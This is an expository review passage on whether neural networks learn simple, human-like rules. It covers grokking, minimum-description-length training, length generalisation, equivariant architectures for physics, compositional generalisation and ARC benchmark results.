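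The retraining experiment is weaker evidence than these increases suggest. On the original measure, accuracy on parasitic gaps rose only from 1.3% to 5.3%. The added sentences closely resembled the test sentences, since both began with phrases such as "I know who John's". As Lan and colleagues acknowledge, a model could pass the easier test just by learning that "who" makes "soon" more likely later in the sentence. The result also comes from a single training run.

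It is also uncertain how well networks stand in for a neutral learner. Lan and colleagues would ideally use one that searches through all programs in a general language such as Python, with no bias for or against human grammar. Current methods can do this only with very small amounts of data. The choice of programming language would also affect which rules count as simple for such a learner, as discussed earlier for Kolmogorov complexity.

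*Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance* (Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock, 2025) argues that the test sentences were confusing. "John's talking to" can be read as "John is talking to", which leads the reader to expect a different sentence. Removing these items raised GPT-2's score on the original measure only from 5.6% to 7.0%. Using sentences with simpler subjects, such as "I know who the story about is likely to amuse soon", raised it to 60%, but there were only ten sets of these sentences. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 judged parasitic gaps almost perfectly in English and well in Norwegian.

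Both replies suggest that parasitic gaps are learnable in principle, but neither shows that a child's input is enough to learn them without innate constraints. Lan and colleagues estimate that GPT-2 learned from the equivalent of more than 700 years of speech, and GPT-4 is a much larger model.

### Do networks learn the way children do?

Some of the networks' difficulties resemble children's. Transformers in POSH-BENCH did better on questions about "the man who did read the book" than on those about "the man who the boy did see", and children also find the second kind of clause harder. But when children make mistakes with auxiliaries, they tend to move the main auxiliary to the front and say it twice, whereas Yedetore and colleagues' networks most often moved the wrong one.

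A study from August 2026 compares networks with people on word order. English speakers say "two fluffy dogs", not "fluffy two dogs". In most languages, adjectives come closer to the noun than numbers do, and numbers come closer than words like "these". This order reflects meaning, since "fluffy" describes the dogs while "two" counts the fluffy dogs. In earlier experiments, people learned an invented language from phrases with only one such word per noun. When they later had to use two with one noun, they preferred the order that reflects meaning, even if their native language has a different one. Some researchers see this as evidence of an innate bias.

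In *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) gave transformers a similar problem. They took 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and rewrote phrases such as "these two dogs" as "these dogs" and "two dogs", so that no noun had more than one type of modifier. Networks of three sizes still preferred the usual order in 70% to 76% of test pairs. A measure of how strongly words are associated with a noun predicted these choices barely better than chance, which suggests that the networks were not simply placing the most strongly associated words closest to the noun.

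The preference can therefore arise without direct evidence or built-in grammatical constraints. But the networks learned from a large amount of encyclopaedia text, which provides many other clues about English, rather than from the speech a young child hears. Their preferences also differed from people's. People are most consistent with combinations like "these fluffy dogs", where the networks' preferences were weakest. The networks were most consistent with combinations like "these two dogs".

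## Do trained networks find the short program behind their data?

An ambitious version of the case for simplicity treats deep learning as program synthesis. On this view, a network's weights are a kind of program, and training is a search that tends to end at a short one, much as Solomonoff's predictor gives most weight to short programs. Arithmetic and artificial languages can test this view because they have exact answers, all of which a short program can produce. It is harder to tell whether a network has learned a rule of English grammar exactly, because speakers sometimes disagree about whether a sentence is acceptable.

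### Modular addition

In addition modulo 113, counting returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Researchers train a small transformer on some of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and test it on the rest. Listing the answers to 30% of the pairs takes about 26,000 bits, but a program for the rule fits on one line.

In 2021 Alethea Power and colleagues reported that networks trained on such tasks first memorise the training pairs and do badly on unseen pairs. Much later in training, with no change in the data, they become almost perfect on the unseen pairs. This was the first reported case of grokking, which Murty and colleagues later observed with English questions.

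Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what one of these networks computes after grokking. It turns each number a into the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. Identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y then give the angle for a + b. Finally, the network scores each possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. The sum wraps around automatically, because 113 steps make k full turns. With k = 1, the answers on either side of the correct one score 0.998, which is almost a tie. The network therefore adds up the scores for several values of k, since answers that are close together for one value are far apart for another.

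### Circuits that need less weight

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why the general method replaces memorisation. Their networks use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Once all the training answers are right, a network can reduce its error further only by becoming more confident, which takes larger weights, and weight decay counteracts that growth. Training therefore favours efficient circuits, which are mechanisms inside the network that produce confident answers with small weights. The general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one, so training gradually shifts weight to it. Generalisation comes late because the general circuit takes longer to learn.

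A memorising circuit needs more weight for every extra example, but the general circuit does not, so the general circuit should be more efficient above some critical amount of data. Marty and colleagues' equation describes a similar trade-off between shortcuts and robust rules, using bits instead of weight.

The account implies, surprisingly, that a network can lose a rule it has already learned if it is trained further on too few examples. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the pairs until they added perfectly, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was below a critical size, accuracy on the other pairs fell to nearly zero, although no example contradicted the exact rule the networks had learned. The critical size was the same whatever the strength of the weight decay, as the theory requires. They also trained 200 networks on sets near the critical size, and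 at least six ended with middling accuracy on unseen pairs.

*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) reproduces the effect with two weights. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2. Within about ten steps it fits the example with weights near (0, 2). Weight decay then moves it slowly to about (1, 1), where the sum of the squared weights is 2 instead of 4, and the model can add any two numbers. But the earlier weights, which approximately double the second number, also fit the example. If doubling had been the intended rule, weight decay would have moved the model away from it.

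### Later tests of the weight account

Studies from 2026 support the link between grokking and the size of a network's weights. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) measures the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, at the moment of grokking. In one set-up, the time to grokking varied sevenfold across a tenfold range of learning rates, but the norm at grokking stayed between 48.7 and 49.1. That norm rose to about 63 with weaker weight decay and also increased with the modulus, so it is not a universal constant. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) finds that changing the activation function affects how fast the norm falls but not the level at which generalisation begins.

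*Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026) varies the learning rule instead. Networks trained by ordinary gradient methods grokked. Those trained by feedback alignment, which sends error signals back through fixed random connections, fitted the training data, but their accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near zero for 15,000 passes through the data. The networks that failed to generalise kept more weight in directions that do not affect the training answers. Weight decay normally removes this weight, but a learning signal that does not follow the gradient can prevent that.

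Other experiments show that grokking does not require a falling norm. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites work by Tanishq Kumar and colleagues in which networks grokked modular addition without weight decay while their norm rose. Varma and colleagues had already acknowledged that grokking sometimes happens without weight decay, and suggested that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to that of weight decay.

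Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, go further and reject falling norms as the primary explanation. They first trained a teacher network on addition modulo 113, then used its output probabilities to help train a student on addition modulo 107. With only 20% of the pairs, the student generalised without weight decay and with a rising norm, whereas networks without a teacher failed even after 30,000 steps. With 30% of the pairs and no teacher, networks without weight decay did not grok within 15,000 steps. Because the teacher had already learned the general method, the student's success reveals little about how a network finds it from the answers alone. Kumar and colleagues' result is better evidence against a purely weight-based account because their networks had no teacher.

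A network trained on modular addition can find a compact, exact rule. But the test is easy, because there are only 12,769 possible inputs and training can cover a large share of them.

### Counting without a limit

The language aⁿbⁿ, which contains strings such as ab and aaabbb, is the first section's example with letters in place of zeros and ones. A program needs only one counter to recognise it at any length, so the language is a test of whether a network has learned to count or only approximates counting over the lengths it was trained on.

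In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) set the weights of an LSTM (a recurrent network with memory cells) by hand so that one cell adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b. This network is correct for any number of a's. They then trained networks of the same design in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the starting weights and the methods for preventing overfitting. The longest training string had 21 a's. The best trained network handled strings with up to 72 a's, but at 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few. On strings with up to 1,500 a's, it got 77.3% of the predictable symbols right.

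Lan and colleagues blame the objective for training's failure to find the exact network, though a poor search by gradient descent would be the more usual explanation. They compared the lowest training loss near the exact network, which was built by hand, with the lowest near the best trained network. A good objective should give the exact network the lower loss.

| Objective | Near the exact network | Near the best trained network |
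|---|---|---|
| Prediction error alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| With a penalty on the size of weights (L1) | 250 | 16.7 |
| With a penalty on squared weights (L2) | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| MDL | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Prediction error alone does not favour the exact network, because a network can reach a lower training error by overfitting. One network trained for longer without a penalty reached a training error of 0.357, but its accuracy was only about 65%. The two penalties favour the exact network even less, because they penalise large weights, and the exact network uses weights of 127 and more to keep its counter from leaking.

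The MDL objective instead penalises the number of bits needed to write each weight as a fraction. In the researchers' encoding, a weight of 127 takes 19 bits. A weight of 0.337, or 337/1000, takes 41 bits, although its square is more than 100,000 times smaller than the square of 127. A small weight can hold a lot of information in its decimal places, and neither standard penalty accounts for that.

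This is strong evidence that small weights and short descriptions can favour different networks, but it concerns one formal language and one network design. Lan and colleagues could examine only networks close to a few others, so another exact network with a better standard score might exist. The code for fractions is also a choice of description language, as discussed earlier, but it includes nothing about counting, so it is much less specific than building in the rule.

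Lan, Geyer and colleagues had earlier trained networks on an MDL score in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021). Some learned aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and addition, and the researchers proved those networks correct for inputs of any length.

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, extended the comparison to six languages, including nested brackets, nested sums and a fragment of English. They started an evolutionary search from a population that included an exact network and compared the networks selected under each objective. On the English fragment, the network selected under MDL needed 2.0% more bits per test string than the ideal, compared with 21.0% under the squared penalty and 39.4% without a penalty. Gradient descent also drifted away from exact networks in the three languages where the researchers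 could apply it. This worsened performance by up to several per cent with a penalty, but only very slightly without one.

MDL did not always keep the exact network either. For strings with two kinds of bracket, it selected a slightly wrong network of 327 bits, although a later search found one of 490 bits that matched the ideal score. The shorter network needed only about 9 more bits to encode the 500 training strings, so its total was lower. At that rate, the exact network would have the lower total only with about 19 times as many strings. As in the bird example, an MDL learner needs enough data for the exact rule's better fit to outweigh its extra length.

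The main practical difficulty is that the MDL score jumps as weights change, so gradient descent cannot minimise it. Abudy and colleagues used up to 48 hours on 252 processor cores for networks far smaller than a modern language model, and they did not test transformers.

### Which programs extend to longer inputs?

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) proposes a way to predict when transformers trained on short inputs will succeed on longer ones, which is called length generalisation. It uses RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, a programming language whose commands correspond to operations a transformer can carry out. The conjecture is that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The restriction matters because full RASP allows arithmetic on the positions of symbols, which the researchers suspected would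 not carry over to unfamiliar lengths, as *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) notes. The conjecture agreed with experiments on a variety of tasks and helped the researchers get transformers to extend addition and parity to much longer inputs.

Later work turned the conjecture into theorems about C-RASP, a language whose programs count the positions that meet a condition and compare the counts. Such a program can recognise aⁿbⁿ by checking that there are as many a's as b's and that no a follows a b. Parity is harder because comparing counts does not show whether an arbitrarily large count is odd. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that an idealised learner generalises to longer inputs on the tasks that C-RASP can express. In its experiments, real transformers succeeded or failed on simple languages largely as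 the theory predicts, even though transformers can represent all of those languages. Parity has a very short program in an ordinary programming language, so generalisation depends on whether a program suits the architecture's operations.

*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that the guarantee describes what an idealised procedure settles on as the training lengths keep increasing. The guarantee does not specify how long the training strings must be. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) gives a finite upper bound on this length for a restricted class of two-layer programs, but *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that no computable bound exists for C-RASP in general.

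A computable limit on the string length needed to tell two programs apart would make it possible to check whether they always agree, by running both on every string up to that length. No procedure can do this for all C-RASP programs, so no computable limit exists. For a smaller class, as expressive as transformers with fixed numerical precision, a limit exists but grows exponentially. Two fairly short programs can therefore agree on every string in a large training set and disagree on longer ones, and the length of the programs is a poor guide to where they first disagree.

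### Orbits without gravity

In these tasks researchers know the program that generated the data. The same is true of simulated planets, where the program is Newton's law of gravitation. The force between a planet and its sun is

F = G·m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict planets' positions in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error). The researchers then fine-tuned it (trained it further) to predict the force on each planet. If the network had organised its predictions around Newton's law, it should have needed only a few examples to learn this.

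The predicted forces were poor. To find the rule behind them, the researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. Symbolic regression found the correct law every time when applied to the predictions of a comparison learner that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

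Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always proposed legal moves, but when fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, they often got it wrong. The wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the right one, so the networks had lost distinctions that did not affect their training task.

The force test is harder than the original task in one respect. One of the two masses in the formula is the planet's own, which has almost no effect on its orbit, so positions reveal very little about it. The comparison learner did not have to infer this mass. Missing information therefore partly explains the failure to recover the full law, but it does not explain why the formulas changed so strangely from sample to sample.

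*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to design choices. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were as unrelated as two distant ones. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the past positions during training, so the network would learn to recover from its own small errors. They then varied how many past positions it received.

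| Past positions visible | Gravitational force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The figures measure how accurately a simple linear formula could read each quantity from the network's internal activity. With 100 positions, the network could fit an ellipse to the path and continue it, as Kepler did before Newton. With only two positions, it had too little of the path to fit an ellipse, so it needed the force to work out how far the planet's path would bend away from a straight line.

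Both methods are compact, so a preference for short programs does not clearly favour Newton's. The elliptical one also gave more accurate forecasts, because using more positions averages out noise. The restriction to two positions is far less specific than the law of gravitation, but the researchers chose it because they knew Newton's equations need no earlier history. They did not repeat the original force test, and all their planets orbited a sun of the same strength. Even if a formula can read a quantity from a network's activity, the network may not use that quantity on a new task.

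### Rules with exceptions

Most real data do not come from a single short program. Most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", but a speaker also has to remember exceptions such as "went". The shortest description of such data is a rule plus a list of exceptions, so a learner that has memorised the exceptions may still have found the rule.

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses this situation mathematically. In its model, a fixed rule labels most examples by which side of a boundary they fall on. The remaining fraction ε, the "facts", gets random labels. The examples are not marked as rule or fact, and the learner must both apply the rule to new cases and recall every fact.

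A learner that can only draw a straight boundary cannot do both. The researchers therefore consider one with a very large number of fixed features, which learns only how much weight to give each. The part of the features that varies linearly with the input captures the rule, and the nonlinear part stores the facts. Let μ₁ and μ⋆ be the strengths of these two parts. For training on squared error, the best ratio is

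μ₁/μ⋆ = 1/√(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1).

With 10% facts, the ratio is about 1.03, so the two parts should be almost equally strong. With 50% facts, it falls to about 0.44, which leaves more room for storage. At the best ratio, the learner recalls every fact and still applies the rule as well as any learner of this kind trained on squared error. With 10% facts and about 2.2 examples per input dimension, it gets 20.8% of new cases wrong, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method.

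But the learner approaches the exact rule slowly. With 100 times as much data, its errors fall by a factor of about 10, while the best possible method's errors fall by a factor of 100. No choice of fixed features or penalty improves this rate for squared error. Farné and colleagues leave open whether a network that learns its own features could match the faster rate and still recall the facts.

One experiment trained a four-layer convolutional network on photographs of cats and dogs with correct labels and 1,228 cars with random labels. The network reproduced the label of every car at the setting that gave its best accuracy on new cats and dogs. A model with fixed random features got many of the car labels wrong at its own best setting for new animals. Learned features can therefore let a network generalise from a rule while memorising the exceptions, although the experiment does not explain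 how training produces such features.

### Is training a search for short programs?

The program-synthesis view fits modular addition well. It fits aⁿbⁿ badly, since the LSTM could represent the exact program, but standard training objectives gave better scores to worse networks. A defender can reply that the objective is at fault and that minimum description length (MDL) fixes it. But then the preference for short programs comes from the designers, and ordinary deep learning does not already contain it in the required form.

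The search method also limits which short programs a network can find. Gradient descent learns a short program much more easily if each step towards it reduces the training error. Some short programs, such as those used in cryptography, generate labels that look random. A network could contain such a program, but gradient descent has almost no chance of finding it, because a nearly correct program predicts the labels no better than an entirely wrong one. By contrast, Nanda and colleagues found that the trigonometric method for addition grew smoothly during training, which suggests that partly built versions were already useful.

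A more defensible version of the claim is that training tends to find programs that are compact in the architecture's own operations and reachable through small improvements. This predicts success on some exact tasks and allows for the failures on others. It also loses much of the original claim's appeal, because knowing that the intended rule is short is not enough to predict whether a network will learn it. One would also need to know how the architecture represents the rule, how heavily the objective penalises it, and whether a different compact rule predicts the training data just as well, as Kepler's ellipses do.

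## When does designed structure help, and can training supply it instead?

Since a network's architecture affects which rules it can easily learn, designers can choose an architecture that suits the task. They can also keep a general architecture and train the network on other data first, so that it starts the task with useful preferences. Researchers can compare the two approaches clearly using symmetry, because in physics and geometry they often know exactly which symmetries the intended rule obeys.

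### What a symmetry rules out

A function f is equivariant to a set of transformations if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every input x and every transformation g in the set. Transforming the input then transforms the output in the same way. If a photograph moves ten pixels to the left, for example, a map of its edges does too. If the output should stay the same, as the label "cat" should, the function is invariant.

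Suppose a picture consists of four pixels in a ring, each black or white, so there are 16 possible pictures. A function from pictures to pictures can give any of 16 outputs for each of 16 inputs, so there are 16¹⁶, or 2⁶⁴, functions. If the function must be equivariant to moving the picture around the ring, the first output pixels for the 16 pictures determine all the others, which leaves 2¹⁶ functions. Convolution also makes each output pixel depend only on a small patch of the input. If the patch is a pixel and its two neighbours, there are eight possible patches, and the function gives black or white for each, which leaves 2⁸ functions.

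| Requirement | Functions that remain |
|---|---|
| None | 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion |
| Equivariance to movement around the ring | 2¹⁶, or 65,536 |
| Equivariance and patches of three pixels | 2⁸, or 256 |

Each training example also provides more information, because the correct output for one picture determines the outputs for its moved versions. At 95% confidence, the Occam bound on the true error of a rule that fits m examples perfectly is about 47/m with no requirement and about 8.5/m with convolution.

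These requirements are not the same as a preference for simplicity, because they exclude some very simple functions, such as copying the picture but always making the first pixel black. If the symmetry is wrong for the task, they also exclude the intended rule. For example, a rotation-invariant network cannot distinguish a 6 from a 9.

Most convolutional networks for photographs are only approximately equivariant, partly because the way they shrink the image between layers treats some positions differently. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) compares 410 image classifiers. Larger models, more data and better training methods reduced violations of symmetry more than an architectural correction did. But these violations were larger on test images than on training images, and larger still on images unlike the training data.

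### Does the advantage survive more computation?

The usual way to teach a network a symmetry is data augmentation, which adds moved or rotated copies of the training examples and changes their outputs to match. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared augmentation with an equivariant design on simulated collisions between solid objects. The networks received a scene at two moments and predicted where every object would be at the next. With small datasets, a standard transformer did much worse than an equivariant one, but it did about as well when it was trained with augmentation for thousands of passes through the data.

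Even with practically unlimited data, the equivariant transformer's error was about half the standard transformer's at every budget tested, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. But two models using the same number of operations could differ as much as tenfold in training time. According to the researchers' fitted curve, ten times more computation would reduce the standard transformer's error by a factor of about 1.9, so slow software could cancel most of the equivariant transformer's advantage.

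Another study, *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025), found that designed structure gives an advantage that grows with scale. Neural force fields are networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one, replacing slow quantum-mechanical calculations. Rotating a molecule should rotate the forces and leave the energy unchanged. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular structures. The error fell in proportion to C^(−γ), where C is the amount of computation and γ depends on the architecture.

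| Architecture | γ | Error left after 100 times more computation |
|---|---|---|
| No built-in rotational symmetry | 0.14 | 52% |
| Equivariant, tracks simple arrows | 0.17 | 45% |
| Uses distances and angles, which rotation does not change | 0.26 | 31% |
| Equivariant, tracks more complex geometric quantities | 0.40 | 16% |

Neither augmentation nor a penalty for breaking the symmetry improved γ for the unconstrained network. *Scaling Laws for Neural Material Models* (2025) also reports that an equivariant network had a lower error than a transformer at every size tested. However, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's four architectures differ in more than symmetry. The best one was equivariant whether or not it tracked more complex quantities, but it improved faster when it did, so some of the benefit may come from better geometric features.

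A network without built-in rotational symmetry can still match the best equivariant ones. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, trained one with 730 million weights on three large databases of materials. On a standard test of predicting which materials are stable, it scored 0.924, compared with 0.925 for eSEN, the architecture with the highest γ in the table. A smaller version trained on molecules predicted energies better than eSEN on all seven test sets and forces better on five. These results suggest that a better unconstrained architecture can avoid much of the disadvantage that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found, but they don't refute the scaling measurements, because they compare finished systems without holding computation fixed.

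### Which symmetries can data teach?

Bigi and colleagues also estimate how many augmented copies each symmetry requires. For rotation, a network would need to train on an atom's surroundings in about 20,000 orientations, and a large dataset already contains similar surroundings in many orientations. The energy must also stay the same when the atoms are listed in a different order. An atom's 30 neighbours can be listed in 30! orders, or about 3 × 10³², which is far too many to train on. Their "unconstrained" network therefore has this symmetry built in, as nearly all modern force fields do.

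A symmetry learned from data remains approximate. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) explains that the error in the symmetry shrinks with the square root of the number of randomly rotated copies, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many copies. Hänseroth and Dreßler tested 64 force fields in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (October 2026), using a strict scale where 1 means exact symmetry. Most networks with built-in rotational symmetry scored above 0.98, while several that had to learn it, including relatives of Bigi and colleagues' network, scored near zero.

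A model can score near zero even when its physical error is small, because the score is very sensitive to error and falls exponentially as error grows. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026) cites evidence that these errors are negligible compared with the models' other errors, but they can matter in particular cases. In one unstable crystal form of titanium, the forces cancel by symmetry, so an exactly symmetrical model leaves the atoms where they are. Bigi and colleagues' network has slight asymmetries, which made the crystal collapse into a different structure. Averaging the network's predictions over many orientations delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Hänseroth and Dreßler do not recommend excluding either kind of network, since the less constrained ones can be faster.

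### Learning to combine words

Designers could also build in compositionality, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested for it with SCAN, a set of about 20,000 commands such as "walk twice", each paired with a sequence of actions. Recurrent networks trained on a random selection of commands got nearly all the others right. In a harder test, "jump" appeared in the training data only on its own, while other verbs also appeared in longer commands. The best network got about 1% of commands such as "jump twice" right. The training data fit both the intended rule and one in which "jump" never combines with other words.

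The intended rule treats words symmetrically, so swapping "walk" and "jump" in a command should swap the corresponding actions in the output. A designer could build this symmetry into the network, but in 2023 Lake and Baroni instead trained a standard transformer on many small tasks, each with its own invented vocabulary and grammar. In each task, the network received a few instructions with their outputs and had to interpret new combinations. Because the words changed meaning from task to task, memorising their meanings didn't help, but learning a general method of combining them did. Changing the meanings works like data augmentation for the symmetry between words.

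When people and the network learned a new set of invented words, people gave the answer implied by the grammar about 81% of the time and the network about 82%. Their mistakes were also similar, but that similarity is weaker evidence because the researchers had included typical human mistakes in the training data. The same method solved the "jump" test but failed when the correct output was longer than any in training.

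The result shows that a network can generalise compositionally without special machinery for handling symbols. But Lake and Baroni designed training tasks that each rewarded composition, so the structure was in the training data rather than the network.

### Preferences from earlier training

Ordinary pretraining can have a similar effect without anyone designing each task. In 2022 Aaron Mueller and colleagues gave the question-formation test to transformers pretrained to fill in missing passages in large collections of text. After further training on ambiguous examples, these networks followed the hierarchical rule in English and German, while networks without pretraining followed the linear rule. Mueller and Tal Linzen later found that pretraining on child-directed speech produced a hierarchical preference with about a tenth as much text as pretraining on Wikipedia or web pages required.

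A preference acquired this way may depend on particular words. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this by training in two stages and changing the code numbers that represent tokens before the second. When both stages used English with the same code numbers, evidence for the hierarchical rule in the first stage raised accuracy after the second by 5.5 percentage points. When the second stage used the same grammar but entirely new code numbers, the gain was only 0.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Keeping the code numbers of 1,000 tokens restored the full gain.

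The researchers froze the transformer's layers during the second stage, so those layers kept whatever they had learned about hierarchy, but the model apparently didn't apply it to the new tokens. Together with the small gains from other languages, this is evidence against a fully abstract preference for hierarchy in a small model trained on 50 million tokens per stage. A larger model trained on many languages together might learn a more general preference.

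Tom McCoy and Tom Griffiths (2025) used a more deliberate method, transferring a chosen prior into a network's starting weights. They began with a Bayesian learner that gives higher probability to languages with short definitions, built from operations such as repetition and recursion. They drew thousands of artificial languages from this prior. For each language, they trained a copy of the network on a few examples and measured how well it predicted other examples from the same language. They then adjusted the starting weights so that the next copy would learn better from a few examples. Yang and colleagues' training on matching brackets gives a network practice with only one kind of structure.

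The resulting network learned new artificial languages from about as few examples as the Bayesian learner, and much faster. An ordinary network needed far more examples. The resulting network also predicted child-directed English slightly better than the ordinary one. The two networks had the same architecture, so the difference came from their starting weights. But McCoy and Griffiths had chosen the operations that made some languages short to define. Their method trains a simplicity bias into a network, but someone still has to choose the description language.

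### Core knowledge and ARC

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it has had. He proposed that machines and people should start from the same core knowledge, the basic concepts that Spelke and other psychologists attribute to infants. His test, now called ARC-AGI-1, relies on ideas about objects, goals, counting and simple geometry. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid.

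*First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) quotes Chollet as writing that the ARC test "does not appear to be approachable by any existing machine learning technique". General-purpose models have since nearly solved it, along with the harder puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 and the games without instructions in ARC-AGI-3. These results are based on November 2026 scores listed by ARC Prize, which runs the tests.

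| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

Players must discover the games' rules and goal by acting. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, this earlier model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It also invented a compact notation for objects, rules and plans. Its best score was 62.7% when it could keep only its own notes between steps, compared with 99.9% when OpenAI's software also preserved its earlier reasoning.

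These results show that training can supply the concepts Chollet had in mind, or something that works as well on his tests, but not that it does so efficiently by his standard. Counting actions measures how much experience a model needs within a game, but leaves out the enormous amount of data it trained on beforehand.

### Compression inside a designed network

CompressARC, which Liao and Gu (2025) describe in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, takes the opposite approach. It has 76,000 weights and no pretraining. For each puzzle, it starts with random weights and trains for about 20 minutes on that puzzle alone. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles with two guesses per puzzle, and won third place among the papers in the 2025 competition, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

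The network turns an internal code, z, into all the grids in the puzzle, including the missing answer. Training minimises

bits needed to specify z + bits needed to correct errors in the known grids.

The missing grid adds nothing to this total, so the network fills it in using whatever compact code describes the other grids. By default, the network treats all colours alike, as well as all rotations, reflections and orders of the examples. If a puzzle gives red a special role, z has to use bits to encode that role.

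In one puzzle, the solver must colour boxes according to which side of the grid they are on. After training, only four of the 18 parts of z still carried information. They recorded where the dividing lines were and which colour went with which direction.

| Ingredient | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Compression | Discourages z from storing the grids without finding their pattern |
| Designed symmetries | Make it cost bits to treat one colour or direction differently |
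| Designed layers | Supply operations such as shifting by one pixel or carrying information along a line |

For comparison, Liao and Gu trained a U-Net, a standard image network, on one puzzle at a time, and it solved 0.75% of the puzzles. The U-Net lacked both the compression objective and the special symmetries and layers, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Liao and Gu also skipped any puzzle whose input and output grids differed in shape and gave the U-Net a zero for it.

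CompressARC's successes and failures suggest that its layers matter a great deal. Liao and Gu attribute its abilities, such as joining dots with lines, to layers they designed for those purposes. It cannot count, repeat an operation many times or rotate a shape. Its equivariance to rotation makes it treat a rotated puzzle like the original, but does not give it an operation for rotating one shape within a grid.

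The method also leaves the network's weights out of the total. Stored at 32 bits each, they would take 2.4 million bits, while a 30-by-30 grid with ten colours takes about 3,000. Liao and Gu acknowledge that counting the weights might improve the results. They argue that the elaborate architecture is justified because a program for the whole collection would state it only once and reuse it for every puzzle. They also used the public training puzzles to improve the design, so it drew on similar puzzles even though the network had not been trained on them. CompressARC is good evidence that compression can find a rule from very few examples when the description language suits the problem, but here the designers had tailored the language by hand.

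### Sutton, Marcus and learned structure

Sutton based his "bitter lesson" on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where hand-coded knowledge brought early gains before general methods overtook it. The ARC scores are now among the strongest evidence for his view, because the leading models did not need a hand-built theory of objects or numbers. Protein folding also supports it. Brehmer and colleagues note that the developers of a leading recent model chose data augmentation over equivariance because they found that equivariance brought no benefit.

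Marcus made his case using AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. He pointed out that its designers had built in a method for searching through possible moves and a convolutional network suited to a board. Sutton doesn't object to building in general methods of search and learning, so the two disagree partly about what counts as innate structure. Marcus's position has stronger support where data can't easily teach the structure, as with the 30! orderings of neighbouring atoms, or where a designed symmetry makes each increase in computation more effective.

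Pretraining supports part of each position. With it, people often do not have to build task-specific structure into a network. But Mueller and colleagues' networks learned different rules from the same ambiguous examples depending on whether they had been pretrained, so the preferences a network brings to a task still matter. A defender of simplicity can reply that pretraining is just more data, and that the hierarchical rule is part of the simplest account of all the text the network has read. That is plausible when the earlier text bears on the new task, but Yamaguchi and colleagues' result shows that a network may fail to connect the two even when the grammar is identical.

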